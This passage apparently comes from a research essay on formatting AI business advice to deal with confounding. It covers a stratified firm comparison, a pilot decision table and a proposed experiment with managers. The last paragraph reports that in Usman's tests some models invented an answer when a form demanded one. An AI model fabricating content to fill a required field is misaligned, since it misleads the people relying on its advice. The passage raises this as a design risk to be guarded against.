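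| Cheapest test | Before the pilot, ask for the same figures split by how well run each firm was before it could have bought the tool. |
| When to change course | Cancel the pilot if the gap disappears in the split and you have no other reason to expect a benefit. Buy the tool if the pilot shows a gain worth more than its price. |

The cheapest test here requires only an email, while the pilot in the earlier example costs $30,000. Whoever rates the firms should not know which ones succeeded, because that knowledge could bias the ratings (the halo effect). If the model has the raw data, it could make the comparison itself, preferably by writing code, which helped models handle confounding in Du and colleagues' benchmark.

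Splitting the 200 firms into well-run and badly run groups would show no gap between firms with and without the tool in either group. But only 20 well-run firms lacked the tool and only 20 badly run firms had it, so the 95% interval around the adjusted effect would still run from about −16 to +16 points. The split would remove the reason to buy the tool but wouldn't prove it useless, which is why the last row allows for other reasons to run the pilot.

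Support for the parts of the answer format varies widely. The rival explanation has the most, because the models in Okumura's study could supply one when a message raised the topic, and considering the opposing case helped people somewhat in Koriat's and Recchia's experiments. Panels have long stated the action and the evidence separately, but their discordant recommendations show that this does not guarantee that the two match. Decision theory and the intelligence standards provide good arguments for including the easiest test and the condition for changing course, but there are apparently no experiments on whether these parts help readers of AI advice.

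An experiment could apply both tests at once. Managers would read the original reply, the same reply with a general warning, or the five-part version, then estimate how much the tool would change their own chance of success and choose what to do. *Show me the evidence* (2026) let participants either use an AI's prediction or do more research, and a business version could add a pilot and a full rollout as options. As in the factorial experiment, some cases should rest on strong evidence.

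The five-part format could also create errors. In Usman's tests, some models invented an answer when a form required one. A required "main rival explanation" could similarly make a model invent a weakness in a sound trial, so that field should accept "none that would change the advice". The evidence field should accept "none supplied", which would have been the correct entry for five of Okumura's six advisory prompts.
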